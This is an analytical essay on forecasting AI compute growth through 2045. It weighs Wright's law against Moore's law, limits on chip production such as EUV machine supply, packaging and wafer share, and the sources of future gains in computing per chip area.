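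In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for predicting technology costs by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Predictability varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

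The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Cumulative production then doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed cost reduction per doubling becomes a fixed reduction per year. For transistors, cumulative production doubled about every 1.2 years, so a 45% fall in cost per doubling works out at 39% a year. Fitting a simple time trend to the same costs also gives 39% a year.

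Adding up production also smooths out its fluctuations, which makes the laws even harder to tell apart. Wright's law had another advantage in these tests because the researchers gave it the actual later production figures, which a forecaster in 2026 would also have to predict.

The statistical match also doesn't show that experience causes costs to fall. Lower prices increase demand, so falling costs can drive production. Costs might also fall because of outside research that would have happened anyway. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports Nordhaus's 2014 argument that ignoring such outside progress makes estimates of w too high. Lafond and colleagues also cite work that found costs falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

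The Second World War offers a better test because military needs, rather than cost, largely determined production. Production also rose and then fell, according to INET Oxford's summary of the research, so experience and time did not move together as they usually do. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, attributes the fall in American military production costs about equally to experience and to progress that came with time. Wartime factories differ greatly from chip fabs, but an even split is a reasonable middle case.

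### If slower production also slows efficiency

Dean gets the more cautious figure of 1.44x by lowering production growth to 1.2x and leaving growth in compute per area unchanged. But under Wright's law, slower production growth would also slow growth in compute per area.

Suppose compute per area follows Wright's law and Dean's medians are right for steady growth. Production growth of 1.3x a year then goes with 1.2x growth in compute per area, which implies an exponent of ln 1.2 / ln 1.3, or 0.695. If production grows only 1.2x a year, compute per area grows 1.2^0.695, or 1.135x. Total growth is then 1.36x a year, instead of the 1.44x it would be if compute per area still grew 1.2x. After 20 years, new compute per year is only a third of what it would be at 1.44x.

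| Growth in chip production | Compute growth if efficiency depends only on time | If half of the efficiency gain comes from experience | If all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.56x | 1.56x | 1.56x |
| 1.25x | 1.50x | 1.48x | 1.46x |
| 1.2x | 1.44x | 1.40x | 1.36x |
| 1.1x | 1.32x | 1.25x | 1.18x |
| none | 1.20x | 1.10x | 1.00x |

These are long-run rates. Efficiency growth would slow gradually, because cumulative production, like the stock of chips, would keep growing quickly for some years after annual production slowed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the boom of 2022 to 2030 might even help progress in the 2030s, since advances in chipmaking take many years, but saw no clear sign that experience had been a major factor recently.

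Nesov's version, with 1.1x a year for investment and 1.4x for price-performance, is more sensitive to slower spending. Its total growth of 1.54x implies that costs fall 42% with each doubling of compute produced, which is between the figures for DRAM and transistors. Slower spending directly reduces the compute that companies buy, and the lost experience keeps prices higher, which reduces purchases again. If spending grew 1.05x a year instead of 1.1x, then under pure Wright's law price-performance would improve only 1.19x a year and compute would grow 1.25x. With flat spending, growth would gradually fall towards zero. If only half of the improvement came from experience, compute would still grow about 1.32x a year with flat spending.

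All of this depends on which production counts as experience. If fabs learn equally from every leading-edge wafer, switching wafers from phone chips to AI chips adds no experience. The AI boom would then have raised efficiency less than one would estimate from AI chip sales, and efficiency growth would slow less when the switch ends.

### One-off gains

Nesov has a point when he objects to Dean's removal of one-off gains. Suppose a 1.4x-a-year trend over 20 years came from ten separate improvements, each of which nearly doubled performance once. A forecaster who could name only the next two, and counted only those, would predict a fourfold gain over the next 20 years. If new improvements kept arriving at the old rate, the gain would be about 840-fold. Past forecasters could not have listed most of the improvements that kept the trend going, but a sensible forecast would have allowed for them.

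The random-walk model is close to this picture, since progress in it accumulates from permanent changes that nobody has to identify in advance. Its drift is the average rate of those changes. However, the model assumes that improvements will keep arriving at that rate, which a long record doesn't guarantee.

Dean has the stronger case where gains have an arithmetical ceiling. AI chips can't use more than 100% of the world's leading-edge capacity, and a profit margin can't fall far below zero for long. Extrapolating even a steady trend past such a ceiling is a mistake.

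Compute per area is different because nobody knows the full list of possible improvements. The historical evidence is mixed. Parallel processing made up for some of the lost growth in clock speeds after the mid-2000s, but energy efficiency never returned to its earlier rate of improvement.

Dean lowers growth in compute per area from 1.35x to 1.2x, which still leaves room for many unknown improvements. If 1.35x were a trend measured over 20 years, the formula would give about a one-in-seven chance of averaging 1.2x or less from 2028 to 2045. His figure is therefore pessimistic by the standard of past trends but not extreme, and the case for it has to come from engineering.

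### Failed technologies and broken trends

The technologies in these studies are not a random sample. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies for lack of clear improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose measured cost rose. Someone forecasting in the past would not have known which technologies to leave out. The results held when Farmer and Lafond randomly removed half of the remaining technologies, but that check can't show how including the 13 would have changed the forecast errors.

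Forecasts for AI chips have a similar selection problem. People ask how long the chips' growth will last because it has been so fast, and luck may have contributed to that speed. Choosing a technology after a good run makes its continued progress look more certain than it is.

Underlying rates also change, and in computing they have changed in both directions. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a 2011 paper by Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues, found that progress sped up in all six of the trends it examined. *Measuring Moore's Law* found that improvement in microprocessor performance slowed dramatically after the late 1990s. The hindcasts include breaks like these, so the forecast ranges allow for them as often as they occurred across all the technologies. But the hindcasts can't show whether a break is especially likely for chips in the 2030s.

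It could take decades to detect a break in the growth rate. Suppose the true rate fell from 1.4x to 1.2x a year. With the shocks used in the worked example, a forecaster who knew the old rate exactly would need about 23 years of new data to rule out bad luck at the usual 95% level. If the forecaster had instead estimated the old rate from a 20-year record, even unlimited new data would not be enough.

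Knowledge of how a technology works can reveal a limit much sooner. Farmer and Lafond used such knowledge to conclude that coal power had little room to get cheaper, without waiting for its cost trend to flatten. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has shown no downward trend for more than a century. Typical plants already turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even a very large improvement, to two-thirds, would only halve the fuel needed.

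## How fast chip production can grow

Counts of factories and machines suggest that chip production can grow at Dean's rate of 1.3x a year until about 2030, but that this rate would be hard to sustain for decades. For a few years AI companies can still take capacity from phones and PCs, and the firms that equip chip factories are expanding quickly. After that, factory capacity would have to grow 1.3x a year.

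### Dean's production model

Dean's April 2025 forecast measures production in chips the size of an H100, so a larger chip counts as more than one.

| Year | AI chips produced (millions, H100-sized) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | |
| 2024 | 5.5 | 1.83x |
| 2025 | 9 | 1.64x |
| 2026 | 16 | 1.78x |
| 2027 | 25 | 1.56x |

Dean estimated from packaging and memory that chip production would grow about 1.65x a year on average from 2024 to 2027. TSMC's advanced packaging capacity had reportedly grown 2.5x in 2024, and the company planned to expand it 1.6x a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat its plan and double capacity each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make, so fewer of them work. The same reasoning gave him the same rate for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

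Dean could ignore wafer supply until 2028 because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 3 and 5 nanometre (nm) lines in 2023, and those lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. (The names refer to generations of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means a newer one.) He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of those lines by 2027. He estimated that the lines were expanding by about 1.15x a year, well below the 1.25x growth he forecast after 2027.

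The difference has to come from AI's share of the production lines, which would need to rise by about 9% a year. A share that started at 40% would reach 100% after 11 years, or after seven and a half years with growth of 1.3x. Even Dean's slower rate therefore relies on a one-off gain in AI's share, unless factories start expanding faster.

Packaging has since grown a little more slowly than he assumed. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects analysts' estimates for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process. The midpoints are 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 70,000 at the end of 2025 and an expected 100,000 at the end of 2026. These estimates imply growth of 1.87x and then 1.43x, without adjusting for more difficult packages. Sales of HBM nearly doubled, from $18bn in 2024 to $35bn in 2025, though changes in price and product mix make this a rough guide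 to quantity.

### AI's share of existing factories

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of the 3 to 5 nm wafers for logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data. Epoch AI infers chip sales from company revenue, converts them into wafers using the size of each chip and the fraction that work, and compares the result with TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices. Errors in any of these inputs would shift the shares, but probably not enough to close such a large gap.

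Manufacturers build lines for CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) almost entirely for AI, while logic lines also serve phones, PCs and networking equipment. An AI company that wants more logic wafers can outbid a phone maker, but it has to wait for a new line to get more packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) therefore calls logic a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025. Packaging was the tightest constraint from late 2024 to early 2025, and HBM became the tightest as packaging capacity grew.

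Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) describe a very different situation a few months later. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, they report that demand has filled TSMC's 3 nm lines. They estimate that AI will take just under 60% of those lines' output in 2026, and their model projects 86% in 2027.

These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's 12%. The SemiAnalysis figure covers only one process generation, which accounted for about 37% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025. It also includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. And the AI industry was moving to the 3 nm process in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an improved version of the 5 nm process, but its Rubin chips and the latest chips from Google and Amazon use 3 nm. Dean had foreseen Nvidia's move, but he treated both generations as one pool and so missed a shortage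 in the newer one.

AI will probably use between a fifth and a third of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2026. At late-2025 rates, the world makes 4.3 million of these wafers a year, including 1.6 million 3 nm wafers from TSMC. AI's 60% share of TSMC's 3 nm output is about 22% of the total. If AI chips on the older lines also need as many wafers as all AI chips did in 2025, AI's share of the total rises to about 33%.

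How long the remaining share can support growth depends on how much faster AI chip production grows than total capacity:

years = ln(final share / starting share) / ln(growth in AI chips / growth in capacity)

The table starts from a share of 30% and treats 90% as the practical maximum, since the world will still want some phones.

| Growth in AI chip production | Growth in leading-edge capacity | Years until AI uses 60% | Years until AI uses 90% |
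|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65x | 1.15x | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 1.25x | 1.15x | 8.3 | 13.2 |

At Dean's near-term rate, the room runs out around 2029. At 1.3x a year, it could last until the mid-2030s even if factories expand only 15% a year. This is the main reason 1.3x looks easy to reach in the early years.

Raising AI's share of leading-edge capacity helps much less over the whole period from 2028 to 2045. If AI uses 45% of that capacity in 2028, its share can only double after that, which adds 4% a year over 17 years. Factory capacity would then have to grow about 1.25x a year for AI chip production to grow 1.3x. If capacity grows 1.15x, AI chip production grows 1.2x, the bottom of Dean's range.

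Memory makers can also switch capacity to AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate how much ordinary memory a fall in phone and PC sales would free up, and their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the bits of memory the world needs in 2026. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so it uses more than a fifth of memory wafers. Switching all the other memory wafers to HBM could therefore increase its output about fourfold, but only once.

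In practice, memory makers have little reason to switch so much capacity to HBM. Prices of ordinary memory have risen so far that it can now be as profitable as HBM, and AI companies would have to pay above their contracted prices to get more HBM. A 10% fall in phone and PC shipments would free only about 3% of the world's memory supply. Each generation of AI chips also needs more memory than the last, so HBM output can grow faster than the number of chips it supports. Rubin carries 50% more HBM than Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, should carry about four times as much as Rubin.

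### How quickly factories expand

Leading-edge output has recently grown much faster than Dean's 15%. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 2.5 million wafers on 3 to 5 nm lines in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, which is growth of 1.53x. Comparing only the fourth quarters gives 1.30x.

Some of that increase can't be repeated. Filling a line that had been running at 70% of capacity raises its output by 43% without new equipment, but TSMC had no spare capacity left by 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected the company to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year and to move some production steps to other factories. Epoch AI also assumes fixed wafer prices, so a price increase would be counted as extra output. The lasting rate of expansion is probably closer to 1.30x than to 1.53x, and may be lower than both.

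Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Chipmakers need cleanrooms, which are large halls with filtered air, before they can install equipment. TSMC had run short of cleanroom space, and Chiam and colleagues didn't expect it to catch up with demand for two years.

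The two or three years it takes to build a chip factory don't limit growth over two decades, because companies can start many factories at once. But they have to order each one based on a guess about demand several years later, and past booms and busts have taught chipmakers to guess cautiously. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025.

By 2026 AI companies were asking for far more than these factories could supply. Patel said that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a gigawatt of new computing capacity every week by 2030, and that Elon Musk wanted 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Nobody has built the chip factories these goals would require. Some smaller plans have firmer funding. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

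### The EUV limit

The number of ASML's EUV machines limits how many AI chips the world can make. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated this limit in terms of the data centre power the chips would use.

One gigawatt of Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of memory. An EUV machine prints one layer of a wafer in each pass. A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 passes, so the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million in total, and the other wafers bring this to about 2 million. A machine that prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips therefore takes about three and a half machines working for a year.

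Patel estimated that 250 to 300 EUV machines were already in use and expected about 700 by the end of 2030. If all 700 made only AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts' worth a year.

He left out improvements in the machines for simplicity, and his figure of 75 wafers an hour is cautious. ASML rates its current model at 230, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Factories don't reach the rated speed on every layer, and older machines are slower, but 230 is about three times his figure. The ceiling rises in proportion to speed, so a fleet that averaged 150 wafers an hour could produce 400 gigawatts' worth of chips a year.

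ASML's sales began growing quickly only recently. *Financial performance*, in ASML's 2025 annual report, gives sales for 2024 and 2025. In July 2026, ASML (2026) announced that it would expand capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. The table covers its standard (low-NA) machines.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | sold |
| 2025 | 44 | sold |
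| 2026 | about 65 | capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | under study |

Customers had already booked nearly all of ASML's expanded capacity through 2027, according to a July 2026 news story on Euronext. By October, ASML thought even this output would fall short of demand. It was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028 but had not set a new target.

If ASML delivers all of these machines, the number in use will grow about 1.25x a year, from roughly 275 at the start of 2026 to 535 at the end of 2028. If output then stays at 110 a year, growth will slow to 1.21x in 2029 and 1.17x in 2030. To sustain 1.25x growth, ASML would have to raise its output every year.

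ASML has missed a target like this before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reports that ASML had planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025. It sold 48 that year, including four of its newer High-NA model. Sales can be lower than capacity, so ASML may have been able to make 90, but the gap shows how far actual output can be from an industry plan.

Patel gave several reasons why ASML can't simply triple production. Its machines combine a light source, two fast-moving stages and a set of optics, each with its own long chain of suppliers. Each machine's optics contain about 18 extremely precise mirrors, mostly from the German company Zeiss, where Patel guessed fewer than a thousand people do this work. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it there, which takes many months.

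Patel also thought that ASML and its suppliers didn't believe demand would grow so much, but that part of the limit has already eased. In March 2026 he expected ASML to make 80 EUV machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. Four months later ASML was considering making 110 in 2028. AI companies could also pay much more for the machines without greatly raising the cost of a data centre. Patel estimated that the three and a half machines needed for a gigawatt of chips cost $1.2bn, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50bn.

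### Three projections for 2030 and 2031

Forecasts of AI chip supply around 2030 appear to differ by more than a factor of ten. The lowest comes from Enverus, an energy-data company, which forecasts that yearly production of AI chips will rise from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 (summarised in Haubert 2026, *The Binding Constraint*).

| Projection | Gigawatts | What the figure measures | AI's share of EUV capacity |
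|---|---|---|---|
| Haubert | 25 | production during 2030 | about 30% |
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | 200 | the most that factories could produce in a year by 2030 | 100% |
| Europe 2031 | about 370 | all AI compute in service in 2031 | below 50% |

The largest figure, 370 gigawatts, is a total that includes chips made in earlier years. Europe 2031 expects growth in that total to have slowed to 1.25x a year by 2031, so about 74 of the 370 gigawatts would be new that year. At 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, making those chips would occupy about 260 of the 700 machines, or 37%. Europe 2031 checks its total against Patel's estimate in a similar way. It calculates that the machines could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts' worth of AI chips between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else, and half of that is 390 to 430 gigawatts.

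Patel's 200 gigawatts is a ceiling that assumes AI gets every machine, which he didn't expect. Altman's gigawatt a week would take about a quarter of that. With Enverus's 30% share, Patel's figure falls to 60 gigawatts, close to the 74 in Europe 2031.

That still leaves Enverus at less than half of the others. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity at the start of 2026. If capacity keeps growing at its current rate of 2.2x a year, the world will add 36 gigawatts in 2026, more than Enverus expects for 2030. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, because a chip uses only part of a data centre's power. Otherwise Enverus's base case is probably too low. Dean's 2025 forecast may also have been too low. It predicted that AI data centres would need 29 gigawatts at the end of 2026, but Europe 2031 estimates that they passed that level almost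 a year earlier.

All three depend on how much EUV capacity AI can take from other products. Haubert reports that AI's share was 20 to 25% in 2025 and rises only to about 30% by 2030, because other customers have already committed to most existing lines. Patel similarly argued that AI could take no more capacity from phones and PCs. But in his own firm's model, AI's share of 3 nm output rises from under 60% to 86% within a year.

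If the number of EUV machines rises from 275 to 700 in five years, EUV capacity for AI chips would grow about 1.28x a year, even with Enverus's small increase in AI's share from 22.5% to 30%. This is almost exactly Dean's rate.

Europe 2031's forecast is also less pessimistic than its final growth rate suggests. Its figures imply that yearly additions rise from 36 gigawatts in 2026 to 74 in 2031, or 1.15x a year. If energy efficiency keeps improving by the 1.34x a year that Pilz and colleagues found, new compute would still grow about 1.55x a year. So a forecast in which total gigawatts grow 1.25x a year can still be consistent with Dean's 1.56x for new compute.

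### Growing 1.3x a year for twenty years

Growth of 1.3x a year multiplies production by 190 in 20 years. If each EUV machine keeps working at the same speed and AI's share of the machines doesn't change, the number of machines would have to rise from 700 to about 133,000. In the final year, ASML or its competitors would have to deliver about 30,700 new machines, compared with about 65 in 2026.

| Yearly growth in production | Growth over 20 years | EUV machines in use | New machines in the final year |
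|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 6.7x | 4,700 | 430 |
| 1.15x | 16x | 11,500 | 1,500 |
| 1.2x | 38x | 26,800 | 4,500 |
| 1.25x | 87x | 60,700 | 12,100 |
| 1.3x | 190x | 133,000 | 30,700 |

Each machine needs 18 mirrors, so building 30,700 machines a year would take more than half a million mirrors a year. The industry now makes roughly a thousand a year. The table also assumes that no machine wears out.

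Faster machines would reduce these numbers considerably. ASML plans to introduce a model in early 2027 that processes 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one, and it sells upgrades that speed up machines already in factories. Patel estimated that the capabilities of EUV machines, mainly speed and accuracy, more than double between the early models and those of 2028. If speed doubled every eight years, it would grow 1.09x a year. Assuming 1.05x is more cautious, since the gain in capability isn't all in speed and newer chips may need more EUV layers.

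AI's share of the machines can also rise. Going from 30% to 90% would triple production, but only once. Combined with machines getting 1.05x faster a year, that would increase production about 8-fold. To reach the full 190-fold increase, the number of machines would have to grow 24-fold, to about 17,000, or 1.17x a year. If machines got 1.09x faster a year instead, about 8,000 would be enough, which requires growth of only 1.13x a year.

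In the final year, ASML and any competitors would still have to deliver between 900 and 2,500 machines, 14 to 38 times ASML's capacity in 2026. That would be a very large expansion for such a specialised product, but 20 years is long enough to train people and build several new supply chains. The original figure of 133,000 machines is best taken as a reason not to assume that production will grow simply by scaling up today's methods.

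High-NA machines could also help, because they print finer details and can do in one pass what may take a standard machine several. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel had begun using them in high-volume production for some layers of some PC processors. The largest manufacturers are moving more slowly. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung plans to start with memory in 2028, and TSMC plans to start in 2030 or 2031. High-NA machines depend on the same kind of specialised suppliers, so they may ease the limit but not remove it.

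A second supplier of EUV machines would make a bigger difference over two decades. Patel thought China might have some EUV machines of its own by 2030. AI companies might also make more of their chips on older lines that need fewer EUV passes, though each chip would do less. Automated factories could expand faster than any of these figures allow, but nobody has built a chip industry that way.

### Wafers and solar panels

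The chip industry's physical output has grown slowly. Manufacturers bought about 5.6 billion square inches of silicon wafers in 2000 and 12.3 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the industry's trade association. That is growth of only 3.4% a year, and shipments fell sharply in 2001, 2009 and 2023. An earlier ASML outlook, reported by SemiAnalysis, projected that wafer capacity would grow faster, at 6.5% a year through 2030, but even that rate would yield only 3.5x growth if sustained for 20 years.

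These totals cover every kind of chip, including cheap ones made on old processes. The roughly 460,000 logic wafers needed for AI chips in 2025 made up about 0.4% of the world's wafer area. AI chip production can grow much faster than the industry as a whole while its share is this small.

But it doesn't stay small at 1.3x a year. If production grows at Dean's 1.65x a year until 2028 and then 1.3x a year until 2045, AI logic chips alone would by then need 1.6 times as much silicon as the whole chip industry bought in 2024. Adding memory, at the ratio of memory to logic wafers in Patel's calculation, would bring AI's total to about six times the industry's 2024 purchases. Even if everyone else's demand stayed flat, the industry would have to expand about 10% a year for two decades, three times its rate since 2000.

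Solar panels are a more encouraging precedent. The world installed about 0.3 gigawatts in 2000, 17 in 2010 and roughly 600 in 2024. Annual installations grew 1.37x a year over the full 24 years and 1.29x a year after 2010. A manufacturing industry can therefore grow at about Dean's rate for more than two decades, and can keep up that pace long after it has become large.

Solar also had advantages that AI chips lack. It started from almost nothing, and even after growing 2,000-fold it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. AI chips will already be using a large share of the most advanced factories when Dean's slow phase begins. Solar manufacturers could buy equipment from many suppliers and copy working factories quickly. Solar prices fell steeply as production rose, and government subsidies supported demand in the early years.

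The comparison with solar panels shows that silicon itself isn't the main obstacle to making more chips. At about 200 watts per square metre, the panels installed in 2024 cover roughly 3,000 square kilometres, while all the wafers chipmakers bought that year would cover about 8 square kilometres. Solar cells don't need patterns a few nanometres wide, so their makers don't have to wait for EUV machines.

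## How much more computing a chip can deliver

Dean's other factor is compute per area, which he expects to grow 1.2x a year after 2028. At that rate, each square millimetre of chip would have to become 38 times as fast over 20 years. The industry's plans for smaller circuits would provide about 1.1x a year until the late 2030s, and the rest would have to come from better chip design. Energy efficiency also has a physical limit, but conventional chips are probably far enough below it for growth of 1.2x a year to last into the 2040s.

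### From the H100 to Blackwell and Rubin

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, lists the H100 at 4,000 trillion operations a second and the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 20,000 trillion. But the B200 joins two processors in one package, each about as large as chipmakers can print in one piece, so it contains about twice as much silicon as an H100. It also reaches its top speed on 4-bit numbers, while the H100's smallest format is 8-bit, and halving the size of the numbers doubles the speed. Adjusting for both differences reduces the fivefold gain to 1.25x.

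The table also uses Nesov's installed costs of $45,000 and $55,000 and Nvidia's power ratings of 700 and 1,000 watts. It treats the chips as two years apart.

| H100 to B200 | Gain | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed per chip, each in its smallest number format | 5x | 2.2x |
| Speed per chip, same format | 2.5x | 1.6x |
| Speed per dollar, same format | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| Speed per watt, same format | 1.75x | 1.3x |
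| Speed per square millimetre, same format | 1.25x | 1.1x |

Compute per area improved so little because TSMC makes both chips on versions of its 5 nm process. Price-performance still doubled because buyers paid only 22% more for an installed unit with twice the silicon. The price probably rose so little because Nvidia's margin and the cost of servers and networking didn't double. Savings like these run out unless the silicon also gets cheaper. Energy efficiency rose partly because Nvidia runs the B200 at a lower power density, about 0.6 watts per square millimetre compared with 0.86 for the H100.

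In April 2025 Dean projected that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would be six times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers and use 2.4 times as much silicon, a 2.5x gain in compute per area. He expected the move to the 3 nm process alone to provide a 1.7x gain. He measured from 2024, when the H100 was the standard chip, to 2027, which gives 1.35x a year. But Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026. Over those four years, the same 2.5x gain is 1.26x a year, close to the 1.25x that Dean later thought possible through 2045.

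Dean's forecast for all AI chips also gives a different growth rate for each measure. From 2023 to 2027, he expects computing per unit of chip area to grow 1.38x a year, computing per dollar of ownership cost 1.35x, and computing per watt of data centre power only 1.24x. At those rates, each square millimetre of AI chip needs about 11% more power every year.

### Where the past gains came from

Speed per Nvidia chip rose about 5,000x in the 12 years from the K20X (2012) to the B200, according to Dally. He attributes the gain to five sources.

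| Source | Gain | Yearly equivalent | Share of growth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats, from 32-bit to 4-bit | 32x | 1.33x | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5x | 1.23x | 30% |
| Newer manufacturing processes, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3x | 1.10x | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2x | 1.06x | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | 2x | 1.06x | 8% |

Together, the gains multiply to 4,800x. A similar breakdown from Nvidia (2023) gave 1,000x in ten years, so the last two years added a fivefold gain. Most of that came from joining two processors and using half as many bits for each number.

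Chips are close to the limit of how much speed they can gain by using shorter numbers. The circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, and shorter numbers also need less memory and wiring. But Nvidia has already gone from 32 bits to 4, and only two more halvings are possible before reaching a single bit. If each halving doubled speed, the total gain would be 4x, and models may not work with such coarse numbers.

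Making instructions more complex will improve efficiency less than it has so far. Every instruction has a fixed energy overhead, because the chip must fetch it, decode it and collect the numbers it needs. Dally's slides put this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older 45 nm process, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used for the arithmetic in a basic multiply-and-add. Nvidia's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction, spread the same overhead over more than 100 picojoules of arithmetic. They first appeared in the V100, which was almost six times as fast as the chip before it. The overhead is now roughly a fifth of the energy used for arithmetic, so removing all of it would save little more.

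Skipping zeros doubles a chip's speed only if developers can set half of a model's numbers to zero in a regular pattern. Forecasters usually leave this gain out, and counts of H100-equivalents use the speed without it. Larger packages increase speed per chip but not compute per unit of area.

Dean's 1.2x covers none of these gains from number formats, zero-skipping or packaging, so Dally's breakdown can't simply be extended to test it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated that growth of 1.35x a year at a fixed number format had come from higher transistor density (about 1.25x) and better chip design (about 1.1x). This seems to conflict with Dally's much smaller figure for new processes. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* also credits the move from 28 nm to 5 nm with only 2.5x, although density rose roughly tenfold in that decade. Dally's process figure probably covers the direct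 effect of faster, more efficient transistors, while much of the benefit of having more transistors appears in his figure for complex instructions, because tensor cores need many transistors.

Better design could still get more computing from each transistor. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) divides the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it does in each clock cycle, which gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, the figure is 49,000, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. A chip with no control circuitry, memory or other overhead could do about ten times as much per transistor. Design gains of 1.1x a year would compound to 6.7x in 20 years, most of that tenfold gain. Real chips can't get rid of all the overhead, so design is unlikely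 to keep up that pace that long without a change in how engineers build multipliers.

### Smaller and stacked transistors

Imec, a Belgian research institute, develops future manufacturing processes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASML. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the dimensions imec expects for each generation. Chip designers work with standard cells, small blocks of transistors that each perform a simple logic function. The area of a cell depends on its height and the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. Multiplying the two gives a good indication of density.

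| Process | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.22x |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.26x |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.23x |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 1.25x |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1.38x |

The whole sequence raises density 3.2x in 12 years, or 1.10x a year, much slower than the historical rate of about 1.25x. Growth of 1.2x a year would multiply compute per area by 8.9 over the same 12 years, so design would have to contribute the remaining 2.7x.

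The roadmap is a set of research goals, and factories may not meet them on time. Intel's current 18A process has a gate pitch of 50 nm and cells at least 160 nm high, so its cells are about a quarter larger than imec's figure for N2. Wccftech reports later dates for some of imec's generations, with A7 in 2034 and A3 in 2040. If A3 arrives in 2040, the density trend falls to 1.09x a year.

The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, projected a similarly slow reduction in gate pitch, from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037, according to Ho and colleagues. The wires can't shrink much further either. Metal pitch, the spacing of the finest wires on a chip, stops falling at about 12 to 16 nm in 2030, according to eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling*.

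Imec's solution is to stack transistors. Digital circuits use two types of transistor that normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other, which makes cells shorter even when the gate pitch stays the same. Imec expects CFETs to enter production with the A7 node at the earliest and to remain in use through at least A3.

Factories can't make stacked transistors (CFETs) yet. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* (2026) describes an improved way of connecting the lower transistors from the back of the wafer. It raised the current through them fivefold and the share that worked from 45% to 85%. This is good progress for a laboratory, but a processor with 100 billion transistors needs almost all of them to work.

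Stacking also takes extra steps. One version of the CFET requires making the lower and upper transistors separately, repeating several critical steps and flipping the wafer twice. If such a process needed 30 EUV passes per wafer instead of the 20 that a 3 nm wafer needs, each EUV machine would print a third fewer wafers. Lower chip production, Dean's other factor, would then offset some of the gain in compute per area.

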